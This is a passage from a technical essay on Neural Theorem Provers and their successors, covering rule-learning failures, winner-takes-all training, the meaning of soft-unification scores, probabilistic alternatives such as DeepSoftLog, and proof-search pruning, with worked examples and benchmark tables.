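Other rules in the list are wrong in a less obvious way. On UMLS the model learned complicates(X, Y) :- affects(X, Y), which has the implication backwards, since complicating something is one way of affecting it. On Nations it learned ngo(X, Y) :- independence(Y, X), which has no obvious justification. Nations has only 14 countries, which make 182 ordered pairs, and 56 predicates that relate pairs. Unrelated predicates can easily hold for many of the same pairs, so the rule may describe the data quite well. Cornelio and Thost give a similar example from another rule learner, that X is male if X is the CEO of a company, which is false even though it might fit the facts in many knowledge bases.

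Inspecting the rules doesn't settle whether a model has learned the right ones, because an odd rule may accurately summarize odd data, and nobody has a list of the true rules behind a real knowledge base. Prediction accuracy doesn't settle it either, and some early figures were too high because of an error that Minervini and colleagues found in the evaluation code behind the 2017 results. When they recalculated the NTP's mean reciprocal ranks, the figures fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship, from 0.75 to 0.61 on Nations and from 0.88 to 0.80 on UMLS.

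### Planting a rule and looking for it

De Jong and Sha avoided the problem by generating the data themselves. They created five predicates and between 60 and 800 constants, and made each predicate true at random. Then they added one rule with one, two or three conditions in its body, so that whenever the body held, the head held too. Some datasets used unary predicates, which take one constant, as in HasBrother(EMILY), and others used binary predicates, which take two.

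They gave the NTP three randomly initialised copies of the correct template, trained it, decoded the copies and checked whether any of them matched the planted rule. They did 50 runs for each kind of rule. Recall is the proportion of planted rules that the model found, which equals the proportion of successful runs because each run had one planted rule.

They also used ROC-AUC to measure how well the model predicted facts it had not seen. The test included only facts that follow from the planted rule, since the others were random and therefore unpredictable. ROC-AUC is the probability that a true fact scores higher than a corrupted one. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5.

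| Planted rule | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, unary | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| One condition, binary | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Two conditions, unary | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Two conditions, binary | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Three conditions, unary | 0.02 | 0.81 |

When the rule had two conditions, the model found it in two of 50 runs on unary data and one of 50 on binary data. It still predicted the rule's consequences fairly well.

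De Jong and Sha suspected that the model was matching the head of the planted rule directly with a predicate in its body. The accuracy of such a shortcut can be calculated from their settings. If the model treats the head of the unary rule with two conditions as a synonym of condition A, every test fact gets a high score, because it satisfies both conditions, but a false statement gets one only if A holds. In the unary data each predicate holds for half the constants by default, so the head is false equally often when only A holds, when only B holds and when neither does. A third of the false statements therefore tie with the true ones, giving a ROC-AUC of about 0.83. The measured value was 0.81. For binary predicates, which hold a quarter of the time by default, the same calculation gives 0.90, and the measured value was 0.89. For the unary rule with three conditions, it gives 0.79, against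 a measured 0.81. The models were about as accurate as they would have been using the shortcut, though this doesn't prove that they used it.

Under the rule Grandfather(x) :- Man(x), HasGrandchild(x), a grandfather is a man who has a grandchild. A model that has learned only to match Grandfather with HasGrandchild will correctly answer that Abe is a grandfather, but it will give the same score to Mona, who is a grandmother. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal this, so someone who sees only a correct answer and a high benchmark score will probably assume that the model has learned what a grandfather is. The proof path does reveal it, because it contains only the fact HasGrandchild(ABE) and one soft match, with no rule and no mention of Abe being a man. A reader who expects a rule should check that the proof contains one and that each of its conditions matches a suitable fact.

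Mean reciprocal rank, a different accuracy measure, did reflect the missing rules. On unary data with two conditions it was only 0.04, and it rose to 0.27 once de Jong and Sha changed the training so that the model usually found the rule. But this measure depends on how many corrupted versions each fact is ranked against, so without the improved model for comparison, nobody could have known that 0.04 was low for this data.

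### Why the direct match wins

De Jong and Sha blame winner-takes-all training: whichever starts ahead, the direct match or the rule, gets all the updates.

Their evidence is strongest for the simplest case, one condition with unary predicates. At the end of training they recorded the confidence of the best copy of the planted rule and the similarity of a direct match between the rule's head and body. The two had a correlation of −0.85. The training curves fell into two groups. In the successful runs the rule's score climbed and the direct match rose only modestly, while in the failed runs the direct match climbed and the rule's score stayed low.

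A correlation can't show which of the two limited the other, so De Jong and Sha also changed the starting point. After random initialisation, they took the copy of the template closest to the planted rule and moved its vectors even closer. The table gives the recall after training.

| Distance to the planted rule | One condition | Two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Reduced by 10% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
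| Reduced by 25% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Reduced by half | 1.00 | 0.90 |

(The 0.42 comes from the same kind of data as the 0.48 above. Other experiments in the paper gave 0.60 and 0.62, which shows how much the result varies with the random start even over 50 runs.)

So the NTP can represent these rules and keep them once it is near them. It fails because training from a random start usually doesn't reach them. The experiment doesn't show that the direct match is the only obstacle, since starting near the rules would help against any competing proof.

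More data didn't solve the problem. Recall for two conditions was still 0.02 with 800 constants. More copies of the template didn't solve it either. De Jong and Sha had used three copies, compared with Rocktäschel and Riedel's 20. Raising the number to 50 increased recall from 0.62 to 0.90 for one condition but only to 0.06 for two, and many more of the learned rules were wrong. Recall also fell when the data had more predicates, and UMLS has 49. For one condition, it dropped from 0.58 with three predicates to 0.34 with ten.

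### Sending the gradient to several proofs

The remedy is to train on several proofs of each fact instead of only the best. De Jong and Sha compute the usual loss for each proof in a chosen set $K$ and add up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[-y\log\rho_k-(1-y)\log(1-\rho_k)\bigr]$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the score of proof $k$, and $y$ is 1 for a known fact and 0 for a corrupted one. They tried two ways of choosing the set. "Top-2" takes the two highest-scoring proofs. "ALL-PATH" takes the best proof of each type, where a direct match with a fact is one type and a rule followed by two facts is another. They also combined the methods by taking the two best proofs of each type.

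| Planted rule | Best proof only | Top-2 | ALL-PATH | Two best of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, unary | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One condition, binary | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Two conditions, unary | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Two conditions, binary | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Three conditions, unary | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

With three conditions, taking the three best proofs of each type raised recall to 0.64, the highest they reported.

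ALL-PATH guarantees that a proof through a rule gets some gradient even when a direct match scores higher. This almost completely solved the problem for one condition, which is good evidence for the diagnosis, but on its own it hardly helped for two conditions. This is probably because proofs through rules also compete with one another, and a wrong rule that starts with a higher score can receive all the gradient for its type.

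De Jong and Sha also tested whether pruning caused the failure. To save computation, their NTP kept only the ten best-matching facts for the first condition in a rule's body before moving to the next, a limit called K_max. On unary data with two conditions, raising the limit to 20 or removing it left the ordinary NTP's recall at 0.02. With the remedy, recall was 0.92 with ten facts and 0.88 without a limit. At least on these small datasets, the problem was that training favored the wrong proofs even though good enough ones had been found.

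The remedy is less effective when the data contain more than one rule, as real knowledge bases do. When de Jong and Sha planted two rules instead of one, recall with the remedy fell from 0.92 to 0.47 for rules with two conditions. Exceptions to the rule did less damage until they became frequent. Recall was still 0.82 when the head held in only 80% of the cases where the body did, but it dropped to 0.34 at 70%.

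Recall counts a planted rule as found if one of the learned rules decodes to it, so it also doesn't measure which proofs a user will see. When the trained model answers a query, it displays the highest-scoring proof, which can be a direct match even if the correct rule is available.

### Later tests

Cornelio and Thost extended the test in the same year. They considered de Jong and Sha's datasets too small and the rules in them too simple, so they wrote a program that generates datasets with random rules, some of which depend on the conclusions of others. The program also removes some facts and adds irrelevant ones. They ran the original NTP and three other rule learners on 120 of these datasets, and gave NTP all the templates it needed.

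They then applied the decoded rules strictly, as a logic program would, and compared the derived facts with those that follow from the true rules. Their H-score is the number of facts that both sets of rules derive, divided by the number that at least one set derives. The R-score compares the rules themselves. Both scores are 1 for a perfect result.

The NTP had an accuracy of 0.92, an H-score of 0.07 and an R-score of 0.18. Only about a tenth of the facts its rules derived were correct. Cornelio and Thost consider the accuracy figure meaningless because nearly all the possible facts are false, so any set of rules that doesn't derive most of them will have high accuracy. AMIE+, a conventional rule miner, had the lowest accuracy of the four systems (0.85) but the best H-score (0.23) and R-score (0.34).

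These results are a fair test of the NTP's printed rules, but the model's own predictions may have been better, because strict application discards whatever the vectors encode beyond the nearest names. The researchers kept every decoded rule regardless of its confidence, since no higher threshold worked better in their search. They ran the original 2017 code, so the experiment doesn't test de Jong and Sha's remedy.

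Later researchers have accepted the diagnosis. Maene and De Raedt cite it when they require that every proof of a query be able to receive a gradient, a condition that the NTP fails. Training on the two best proofs of each type doesn't meet this condition either, because the remaining proofs still receive no gradient. Within each chosen proof, the minimum still passes the gradient to a single match. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, Cui, Chionh and colleagues (2025) still call training NTPs "a significant challenge" and name sparse gradients as one cause.

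## What the matching scores mean, and when one proof is enough

An NTP's score for a query is always the highest similarity threshold at which the query still has a proof. Take grandpaOf(ABE, BART), which scores 0.90, and suppose a Prolog program treats two names as the same whenever their similarity reaches a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.90, the program can prove the query through R1. At 0.91, it rejects the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, and no proof is left. The score equals this threshold because a proof holds only if its weakest match reaches the threshold, and the query needs only one such proof.

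De Jong and Sha warn that the score isn't a normalized probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Most readers would guess that 0.90 means a 90% chance that Abe is Bart's grandpa. The training loss encourages this misreading, since Rocktäschel and Riedel call the loss a negative log-likelihood and use the score in place of a probability.

NTP scores don't combine the way probabilities do. If a proof needs six independent matches and each has a 90% chance of being right, all six are right only 53% of the time, but an NTP takes the minimum and scores the proof 0.90. The score can also be too low. If a query has ten independent proofs that each have a 20% chance of being right, at least one is right 89% of the time, but an NTP takes the maximum and scores the query 0.20. The minimum and maximum would be correct if every match were right whenever a lower-scoring match was, but nothing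 in the training ensures this.

The training data are another obstacle. They contain four corrupted statements for every known fact, so even a score that matched the training frequencies perfectly would reflect that ratio, which will differ from the ratio in a user's queries.

### White, grey and black

Maene and De Raedt list four properties that soft unification should have if its scores are to make sense and training is to work:

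- **No redundancy.** Replacing one soft match in a proof with a detour through a third symbol must not raise the proof's score.
- **Well-defined scores.** Two logically equivalent programs must give every query the same score.
- **Connectedness.** A symbol can lie between two others, more similar to each of them than they are to each other.
- **Gradients that are not sparse.** Every proof of a query must be able to receive a training signal.

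The NTP has only the third. Maene and De Raedt illustrate it with colours, where white and grey have a similarity of 0.5, as do grey and black, but white and black have a similarity of only 0.25. These numbers fit the NTP's formula exactly if grey lies halfway between white and black.

The same colours show how two of the other properties fail. Here are two ways to define when two shades are the same, following the pattern of Maene and De Raedt's proof:

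```
Program A   sameShade(X, X) :- shade(X)
            shade(WHITE)   shade(GREY)   shade(BLACK)

Program B   sameShade(WHITE, WHITE)
            sameShade(GREY, GREY)
            sameShade(BLACK, BLACK)
            shade(WHITE)   shade(GREY)   shade(BLACK)
```

Prolog derives the same facts from both programs, but an NTP scores the query sameShade(WHITE, BLACK) differently in each. In program A, X has to stand for both shades, so the prover must match WHITE with BLACK, and the score is 0.25. (This follows Maene and De Raedt's reading of the original pseudocode, which doesn't specify how to compare two constants bound to one variable.) In program B, the prover can use the fact about grey. It matches WHITE and BLACK with GREY at 0.5 each, and the score is the minimum, 0.5. Replacing the rule with a list of its consequences therefore doubles this query's score.

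The detour through grey is also redundant, but it raises the score. The highest-scoring path may therefore contain an irrelevant intermediate name, simply because two short hops score better than one long one.

One could rule out such detours by requiring the direct similarity to be at least as high as that of the weaker hop. But then white and black would need a similarity of at least 0.5, and grey could no longer lie between them. Maene and De Raedt prove that no prover that takes the minimum can have both connectedness and a guarantee against redundancy.

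Multiplying the scores removes the conflict, because two hops of 0.5 then give 0.25, the same score as the direct match. Maene and De Raedt show that, for a symmetric similarity that gives identical symbols 1, a detour never scores higher than the direct match under multiplication if and only if the similarity has the form exp(−distance). The NTP's similarity already has this form, so the conflict comes from taking the minimum. With a Gaussian similarity, exp(−distance²), a detour could score higher even under multiplication. If white and black again had a similarity of 0.25, each hop would score 0.71 and the detour 0.5.

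The failure of the last property is the winner-takes-all training that de Jong and Sha diagnosed. In Maene and De Raedt's slides on the paper, a program contains the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, plus the rule that locatedIn is transitive. The query is whether the thing in a picture is located in France. It has these proofs, among others:

| Proof | Matches below 1 | NTP score |
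|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, using both facts | picture/EIFFEL_TOWER 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Paris is in France" directly | picture/PARIS 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" directly | picture/EIFFEL_TOWER 0.9, FRANCE/PARIS 0.5 | 0.5 |

The NTP outputs 0.9, and training leaves the match between the picture and Paris alone.

### A match as an uncertain event

Maene and De Raedt's system, DeepSoftLog, extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. ProbLog treats each such fact as an independent event. A statement's score is the total probability of the *possible worlds* (combinations of true and false facts) in which the statement holds.

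In their introductory example, an alarm goes off if there is an earthquake (probability 0.2) or a landslide (0.1). Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it (0.5). The query "Mary calls" has two proofs, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Adding them gives 0.15, which is too high because it double-counts the worlds with both an earthquake and a landslide. The correct answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14.

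DeepSoftLog adds soft matches to this scheme as further uncertain facts. If two names have a similarity of 0.90, the program contains the fact that they match, with probability 0.90. The programmer marks which names have embeddings, and all others must match exactly. This helps readers of the proofs, because soft steps can occur only where the program allows them.

In the grandpa example, the proof through R1 needs one uncertain event, that grandpaOf matches grandfatherOf, so its probability is 0.90. The direct proof from F3 needs the same event and also a match between BART and LISA, which gives 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. To combine the two, a careless program might treat them as independent and compute

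$$1-(1-0.90)(1-0.765)=0.9765$$

But in every world where the F3 proof works, grandpaOf matches grandfatherOf, so the R1 proof works too. The probability that at least one of them works is therefore 0.90, and the F3 proof adds nothing to it, even though its own probability is high.

The ten weak proofs, which mattered to nobody in the NTP, do add a little. Eight of them also use R1, so they need the same match and make no difference. The other two match the query directly with F1 or F2. Each of these needs two matches at 0.20, so it has a probability of 0.04, and neither involves grandfatherOf. They raise the total to

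$$1-(1-0.90)(1-0.04)(1-0.04)\approx 0.908$$

False statements score lower than before, because their proofs usually need several bad matches. If a match and its mirror image count as one event, the score of parentOf(LISA, ABE) falls from 0.20 to about 0.08.

To get such totals right, DeepSoftLog collects the proofs into one logical formula and *compiles* it, rewriting it so that sums and products count every world exactly once. This step can take a great deal of computation. An NTP can skip it because the maximum of a number and itself is that number, so overlapping proofs don't distort the score.

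Overlaps between proofs are easy to miss when calculating by hand. Maene and De Raedt give earthquake and landslide a similarity of 0.5 and write that deleting the landslide fact leaves the probability of Mary calling unchanged, but it drops from 0.14 to 0.10. The landslide proof still has a value of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. However, it now relies on the earthquake, so it holds only in worlds where the earthquake proof also holds, and it adds nothing to the total.

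Maene and De Raedt compared the systems on Countries, using the same rule templates, embedding size and training objective as the NTP. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is a perfect score. The Conditional Theorem Prover, a later system related to the NTP, learns without templates.

| System | Easiest version | Middle version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
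| NTP | 90.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 |
| Greedy NTP | 100.0 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| Conditional Theorem Prover | 100.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSoftLog | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |

They also tested DeepSoftLog on the middle version of the task with parts of its scoring replaced. Switching to the minimum and maximum reduced the score from 97.7 to 23.7, and switching to a Gaussian similarity reduced it to 28.3. These drops are weaker evidence for the properties than they look, because the original NTP also uses the minimum and maximum and scored 87.4 on the same task. The 23.7 shows how badly fuzzy scoring works inside a system whose other settings suit probabilities, not the best that fuzzy scoring can do.

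### Making the matches agree with one another

DeepSoftLog still gives the two shade programs different scores. In program A, the query sameShade(WHITE, BLACK) succeeds only if WHITE matches BLACK, which has a probability of 0.25. In program B, the query can also succeed through grey. This detour also has a probability of 0.25, so it no longer beats the direct match. But it uses different events, so it raises the total to 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375.

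Maene and De Raedt prove that DeepSoftLog's scores are well defined. Their proof treats each match as an ordinary uncertain fact, and programs that are equivalent in that sense get equal scores. Programs A and B are no longer equivalent once the matches are written out. The additional 0.1875 in program B comes entirely from worlds in which white is the same as grey and grey is the same as black, but white is not the same as black. Such worlds are impossible if a match is supposed to mean "treated as the same".

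Maene and Tsamoura take up this problem in *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs*. They show that similarity in the embedding space violates the transitive law, by which two things that are each the same as a third are the same as each other. In their *equivalence semantics*, a program defines a probability distribution over equivalence relations, that is, over the ways of sorting all the symbols into groups whose members count as the same. Three shades can be sorted in five ways, and the following probabilities reproduce the similarities from before:

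| Grouping | Probability |
|---|---|
| White, grey and black all the same | 0.25 |
| White and grey the same, black separate | 0.25 |
| Grey and black the same, white separate | 0.25 |
| White and black the same, grey separate | 0 |
| All three separate | 0.25 |

White and grey share a group with probability 0.5, as do grey and black, while white and black share one with probability 0.25. Programs A and B now both give the query 0.25. The path through grey succeeds only in the first grouping, where white and black already share a group.

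A real knowledge base has too many of these groupings to list, since even ten symbols have 115,975. Maene and Tsamoura therefore build the distribution from latent (hidden) random variables and offer both exact and approximate methods for computing scores. In a toy example, the hidden variables are random labels, one per symbol, and symbols count as the same if their labels agree. Grey always gets label 1, white gets 1 or 2 with equal chance, and black gets 1 or 3 with equal chance. This produces exactly the table above, and transitivity holds automatically because agreement between labels is transitive.

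A reader can use transitivity to check a list of similarities. In the picture example, it matches the Eiffel Tower at 0.9 and Paris at 0.6. If these scores are probabilities of being the same thing, the probability that both matches hold is at least 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. In worlds where both hold, the Eiffel Tower and Paris must also be the same thing, so this has a probability of at least 0.5 too. The conclusion follows unless DeepSoftLog allows worlds in which the picture is the same as both but the two differ.

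Maene and Tsamoura report an improvement of up to 42% over the systems listed on their project page, *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence*: the NTP, the Greedy NTP, the Conditional Theorem Prover and DeepSoftLog. That figure is the largest gain in prediction, so it doesn't indicate how much a typical task improves. Explanations benefit separately, because their matches can no longer contradict one another.

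### Borrowing from link predictors

Cui and colleagues try to improve the vectors that the score depends on, without addressing what the score means. They use knowledge-graph embedding (KGE) methods, the family of link predictors that includes ComplEx. These methods train more smoothly than an NTP, but Cui and colleagues note that they often lack the interpretability of a logic program.

One of their strategies organizes the NTP's embedding space, which they describe as poorly structured, using what KGE methods learn about the structure of a knowledge base. This continues the idea behind Rocktäschel and Riedel's joint training with ComplEx. Another strategy replaces the NTP's operations with fast KGE operations. On WN18RR, a version of the WordNet benchmark without most of the reversed duplicates, this made evaluation more than 1,000 times faster with a mild loss of accuracy. Overall, they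 report substantial improvements in accuracy and efficiency.

Better-organized embeddings leave the proof search in place, as joint training did, but when a KGE operation replaces part of the search, that part has no rules or facts to print. An explanation of the faster system should mark where the proof ends and the link predictor begins, or readers will credit the whole answer to the proof.

### Explaining a total

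*DeepProofLog* (2025), another probabilistic prover, contrasts its task with automated theorem proving, where any valid proof is enough. A neurosymbolic system has to weigh several proofs against one another. The NTP falls between the two because it compares all the proofs but uses only the best one.

When a system does combine its proofs, showing the best one is no longer a complete explanation. In the picture example, DeepSoftLog's treatment of the three listed proofs gives a total of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The third proof adds nothing, because it needs the picture to match the Eiffel Tower, and that match is enough for the first. The 0.96 is made up as follows:

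| Worlds in which the query holds | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the Eiffel Tower proof works | 0.36 |
| Only the Paris proof works | 0.06 |
| Both work | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.96 |

A faithful account has to give both proofs and their shares of the total score, most of which belongs to both proofs at once. Reporting "0.9 and 0.6" would hide this overlap. Both proofs would look weak if the report gave only what each contributes alone, 0.36 and 0.06. A short explanation could list the proofs in order with a running total of 0.90 after the first and 0.96 after the second. The running total is always a lower bound on the full score, so it works like the single path of an NTP, and the reader can see how much is still missing.

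Such a list should include the proofs that add the most to the score, which aren't always the most probable ones. For grandpaOf(ABE, BART), the two most probable proofs are the R1 proof at 0.90 and the F3 proof at 0.765, but the second adds nothing. The two proofs at 0.04 together supply the remaining 0.008. However, if the system saves time by using only its *k* most probable proofs, as DeepSoftLog can, those proofs do determine the score it reports. Maene and De Raedt warn that this shortcut brings back the NTP's training problem.

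The best proof explains least when a score comes from many weak proofs. Soft matching makes this likely because it adds many proof paths that ordinary unification would reject, as *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* points out. Rule learners that count paths can have the same problem. The ten independent proofs with a probability of 0.20 each, for example, give a combined score of 0.89. Any of them could be printed as the best proof, but it would look like a poor reason for a confident answer, and removing it would only lower the score to 0.87.

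## What is lost when the search keeps only the closest facts and rules

An NTP outputs the score of its best proof, so leaving out every other proof would not change the output. But the NTP usually has to score the proofs to find the best one, and there are far too many to score them all.

### How the number of proofs grows

In the family knowledge base, with three facts and one rule, a query has twelve proofs: three direct matches and nine through R1. In general, a knowledge base with $F$ facts and $R$ rules of R1's shape gives

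$$F + R\,F^2$$

proofs, if each proof may use one rule. An NTP has to score them all, because a poor match lowers a proof's score without ending it.

Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of one such rule and 1,000 facts. Any fact can bind Z in the first part of the body, and each binding can then be combined with any of the 1,000 facts in the second part, which makes a million proofs. With the 151,442 facts of WN18, a single rule has about 23 billion proofs. A third part in the body raises the count to $F^3$ for $F$ facts, so even Countries, with 1,158 facts, would have about 1.6 billion proofs for each copy of the longest template.

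The number of proofs also grows with depth. If the prover could use R1 a second time to prove each part of R1's body, the family query would have 3 + 12² = 147 proofs, and 21,612 with one more level. An NTP doesn't apply the same rule twice in a proof, but several rules of the same shape have the same effect. Morris, Minervini and Blunsom (2022) show in *Learning Proof Path Selection Policies in Neural Theorem Proving* that the computation for a related prover grows as $(nm)^d$, where $n$ is the number of rules to try at each step, $m$ is the maximum number of parts in a rule's body, and $d$ is the depth.

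### Three steps towards a smaller search

The 2017 NTP already limited its search by keeping only the K best matches for the first part of a rule's body. De Jong and Sha later tested this limit, called K_max. With 1,000 facts and K = 10, it reduces the million proofs to 10,000. Rocktäschel and Riedel assume that a match outside the top K is unlikely to be in the best proof. They acknowledge that the gradient is then no longer guaranteed to be exact, but they expect a close approximation if K is large enough.

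This shortcut still compares every goal with every fact. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, avoided this by choosing facts with a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored vector closest to a given one. They used an existing index that links each stored vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the goal, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, it sometimes stops at a fact that is close but not the closest.

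The Greedy NTP, published the following year, also limits the rules. It groups the facts and rules by template, so that all rules of the shape `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)` form one group. For each goal, it then keeps the few closest facts and, from each group of rules, the few whose heads are most similar to the goal. Grouping stops the facts from crowding out the rules, and one shape of rule from crowding out another. With ten facts and two rules kept, a two-part template on WN18 contributes 200 proofs in total, compared with 23 billion for each rule in a full search.

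Selecting rules by their heads is a sensible starting point. For the goal sister(JOSHUA, CINDY), an example from Morris and colleagues, a prover should try a rule that concludes something about sisters before one that concludes something about fathers. Prolog does this automatically because only the sister rule matches the goal.

During training, the embeddings change after every batch, but the Greedy NTP rebuilds its index only every ten batches. Between rebuilds, it selects facts using outdated vectors. It still computes scores from the current vectors, so a stale index can lead to the wrong choice of facts but not to a wrong score for the chosen ones. Code that extracts proofs from a finished model should rebuild the index first.

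### Which steps are exact

If a proof consists of one match with one fact, a search that keeps only the closest fact still finds the best proof, because the proof's score is the score of that match.

However, the index can rank facts differently from the NTP if it measures distance differently. The NTP scores a fact by the largest of three distances (for the predicate and the two constants), while an index might join the three vectors into one and measure straight-line distance. Suppose one fact is 0.5 away from the goal in all three positions, and another is 0.7 away in the predicate and identical otherwise. The NTP scores the first fact higher (0.61 against 0.50), but the index returns the second because its straight-line distance is smaller (0.70 against 0.87).

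Choosing the closest fact is also exact inside a rule, as long as no later step depends on that choice. In the rule part_of(X, Y) :- has_part(Y, X), the query fixes both X and Y, so the fact closest to the body is the best one. In R1, the fact chosen for fatherOf(X, Z) also determines Z and therefore the next goal, so the closest fact may not lead to the best proof.

| Step | Exact or heuristic |
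|---|---|
| Taking the nearest fact for a one-step proof | Exact |
| Taking the nearest fact for the last part of a rule's body | Exact |
| Taking the nearest facts for a part that binds a variable used later | Heuristic |
| Taking the rules whose heads are closest to the goal | Heuristic |
| Looking up neighbours in an approximate or outdated index | Heuristic |

The first two rows hold only if the index really finds the nearest fact.

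### Two good proofs that the search misses

Suppose the query is livesIn(MOE, USA), no fact matches it well directly, and the model has two rules of the same shape:

```
A   residesIn(X, Y) :- bornIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
B   basedIn(X, Y) :- worksIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
```

The query matches the head of A at 0.90 and the head of B at 0.80. The knowledge base contains employedIn(MOE, SPRINGFIELD) and locatedIn(SPRINGFIELD, USA), but no birthplace for Moe. The predicate employedIn has a similarity of 0.95 to worksIn and 0.30 to bornIn.

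| Rule | Head | Body | Proof score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A full search returns 0.80 with rule B. If the prover keeps only one rule per template, it keeps rule A and returns 0.30, because it chooses the rule whose head is most similar to the question before looking for evidence that satisfies the rule's body.

A good match in the head doesn't make the rule true, either. The 2018 system learned the rule has_part(X, Y) :- similar_to(Y, X) from WordNet, with a confidence of 0.998. It means that if Y is similar to X, then Y is part of X. Its head must be at least as close to has_part as the confidence indicates, so a prover that kept only one rule of this shape would keep it over any better rule whose head was slightly further away.

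The second failure involves the choice of facts. Let the query be grandfatherOf(ABE, BART), and let the prover use R1, which now has to prove fatherOf(ABE, Z) and parentOf(Z, BART). The knowledge base has taken its facts from two sources that use different names for fathers:

```
fatherOf(ABE, HERB)
dadOf(ABE, HOMER)
parentOf(HOMER, BART)
```

The similarity between fatherOf and dadOf is 0.90, and between all other pairs of different names it is 0.20. The closest fact to fatherOf(ABE, Z) is fatherOf(ABE, HERB), which matches perfectly. If the prover keeps only this fact, it binds Z to HERB and then has to prove parentOf(HERB, BART). The closest match for that has HOMER in place of HERB, so the proof scores 0.20. If the prover keeps two facts, it also tries dadOf(ABE, HOMER), which matches at 0.90 and binds Z to HOMER. parentOf(HOMER, BART) then matches perfectly, so the query scores 0.90.

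A pruned search can therefore give a lower score after somebody adds a true fact. Without the fact about Herb, the prover that keeps one fact would have chosen dadOf(ABE, HOMER) and returned 0.90. Adding a fact can't lower the score in a full search, because it adds proofs without removing any.

### Pruning that keeps the best proof

A prover can skip branches without risking the best proof, because the score of a proof never rises as the proof grows. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019) use this in *NLProlog*, a system that answers questions by chaining sentences from a text. Their prover ignores matches below a threshold that the user sets. Whenever it finishes a proof with a higher score, it raises the threshold to that score and drops every branch below it. For example, once it has finished a proof at 0.85, it can drop a branch at 0.40, because that branch can only lead to proofs at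 0.40 or less. The prover is guaranteed to find the best proof if its score reaches the user's threshold.

In the family example, such a prover starts with a threshold of 0.5 and immediately rejects the direct matches with F1 and F2. It finishes the F3 proof with a score of 0.85 and raises the threshold. The match with R1's head scores 0.90, which is still above the threshold, so the prover moves on to R1's body. Only F1 can prove the first part of the body, and only F2 can prove the second. The prover returns 0.90, the same answer as the full search, after finishing two of the twelve proofs.

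Weber and colleagues found this step crucial for making the search fast enough on their data. It helps less with false statements, because no good proof raises the threshold and the prover has to search everything above the starting value. But a failed search means that no proof within the depth limit scores above the threshold.

Even this exact method can lose part of an explanation. If R1 came first in the knowledge base, the prover would find the 0.90 proof immediately and then reject F3, because its match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf is no better than 0.90. The answer would be right, but the user would never see the rival argument that Bart is a lot like Lisa. A proof that exactly tied the best score would be lost in the same way. To report runners-up too, a prover has to keep its threshold somewhat below the best score, for example by 0.1.

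Systems that add up their proofs have no equally safe way to cut, because the weaker proofs also count. The ten independent proofs at 0.20 together give 0.89, but any three of them give only 0.49. Researchers restrict the search anyway. *DPNL* (2026) describes two current examples, Scallop, which keeps at most *k* high-probability proofs, and an approximate version of DeepProbLog, which uses a guided search to focus on the most probable ones. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) classes using the *k* best proofs as a biased approximation. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) says the best proofs are hard to find, especially when the neural network is very unsure of its inputs, and reports that keeping only the top *k* significantly reduces performance.

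### What the benchmarks show

The 2018 system kept one fact per goal. Minervini and colleagues also tried keeping two, five and ten, and noticed no real difference. Compared with the NTP's published results, their system did much better on the hardest version of Countries (85.6 against 56.7) but worse on UMLS, where its mean reciprocal rank was 0.76 against 0.88. They suggest that the approximate index sometimes missed the closest fact. That may be so, but then keeping ten facts should have helped, because an index that narrowly misses the closest fact would usually include it among the closest ten.

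They could also train on a WordNet dataset with 112,581 facts, which had not been possible before. They report that the method mainly saved memory and reduced running time less. Their model's test accuracy in telling true statements from false ones was 65.7%, slightly below the 68.3% of a simple link predictor.

The Greedy NTP paper reports that the new model was orders of magnitude more efficient than the NTP and about as accurate. The accuracy comparison depends on which NTP figures one uses, because the 2017 evaluation code inflated the original ones. The next table gives the mean reciprocal ranks. The Greedy NTP figures come from *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020), and "with attention" refers to the version that builds its rules from weighted averages of known predicates.

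| Knowledge base | NTP, as published | NTP, corrected | Greedy NTP | Greedy NTP with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.759 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.645 |
| UMLS | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.857 |

Pruning seems to reduce accuracy on Nations and UMLS when the Greedy NTP is compared with the published figures, but the Greedy NTP scores higher than the corrected figures on every dataset. The 2018 comparison used the published figures, and its own results may contain the same error. Its system scored 0.81 on Nations, well above the Greedy NTP, which would be surprising without that error.

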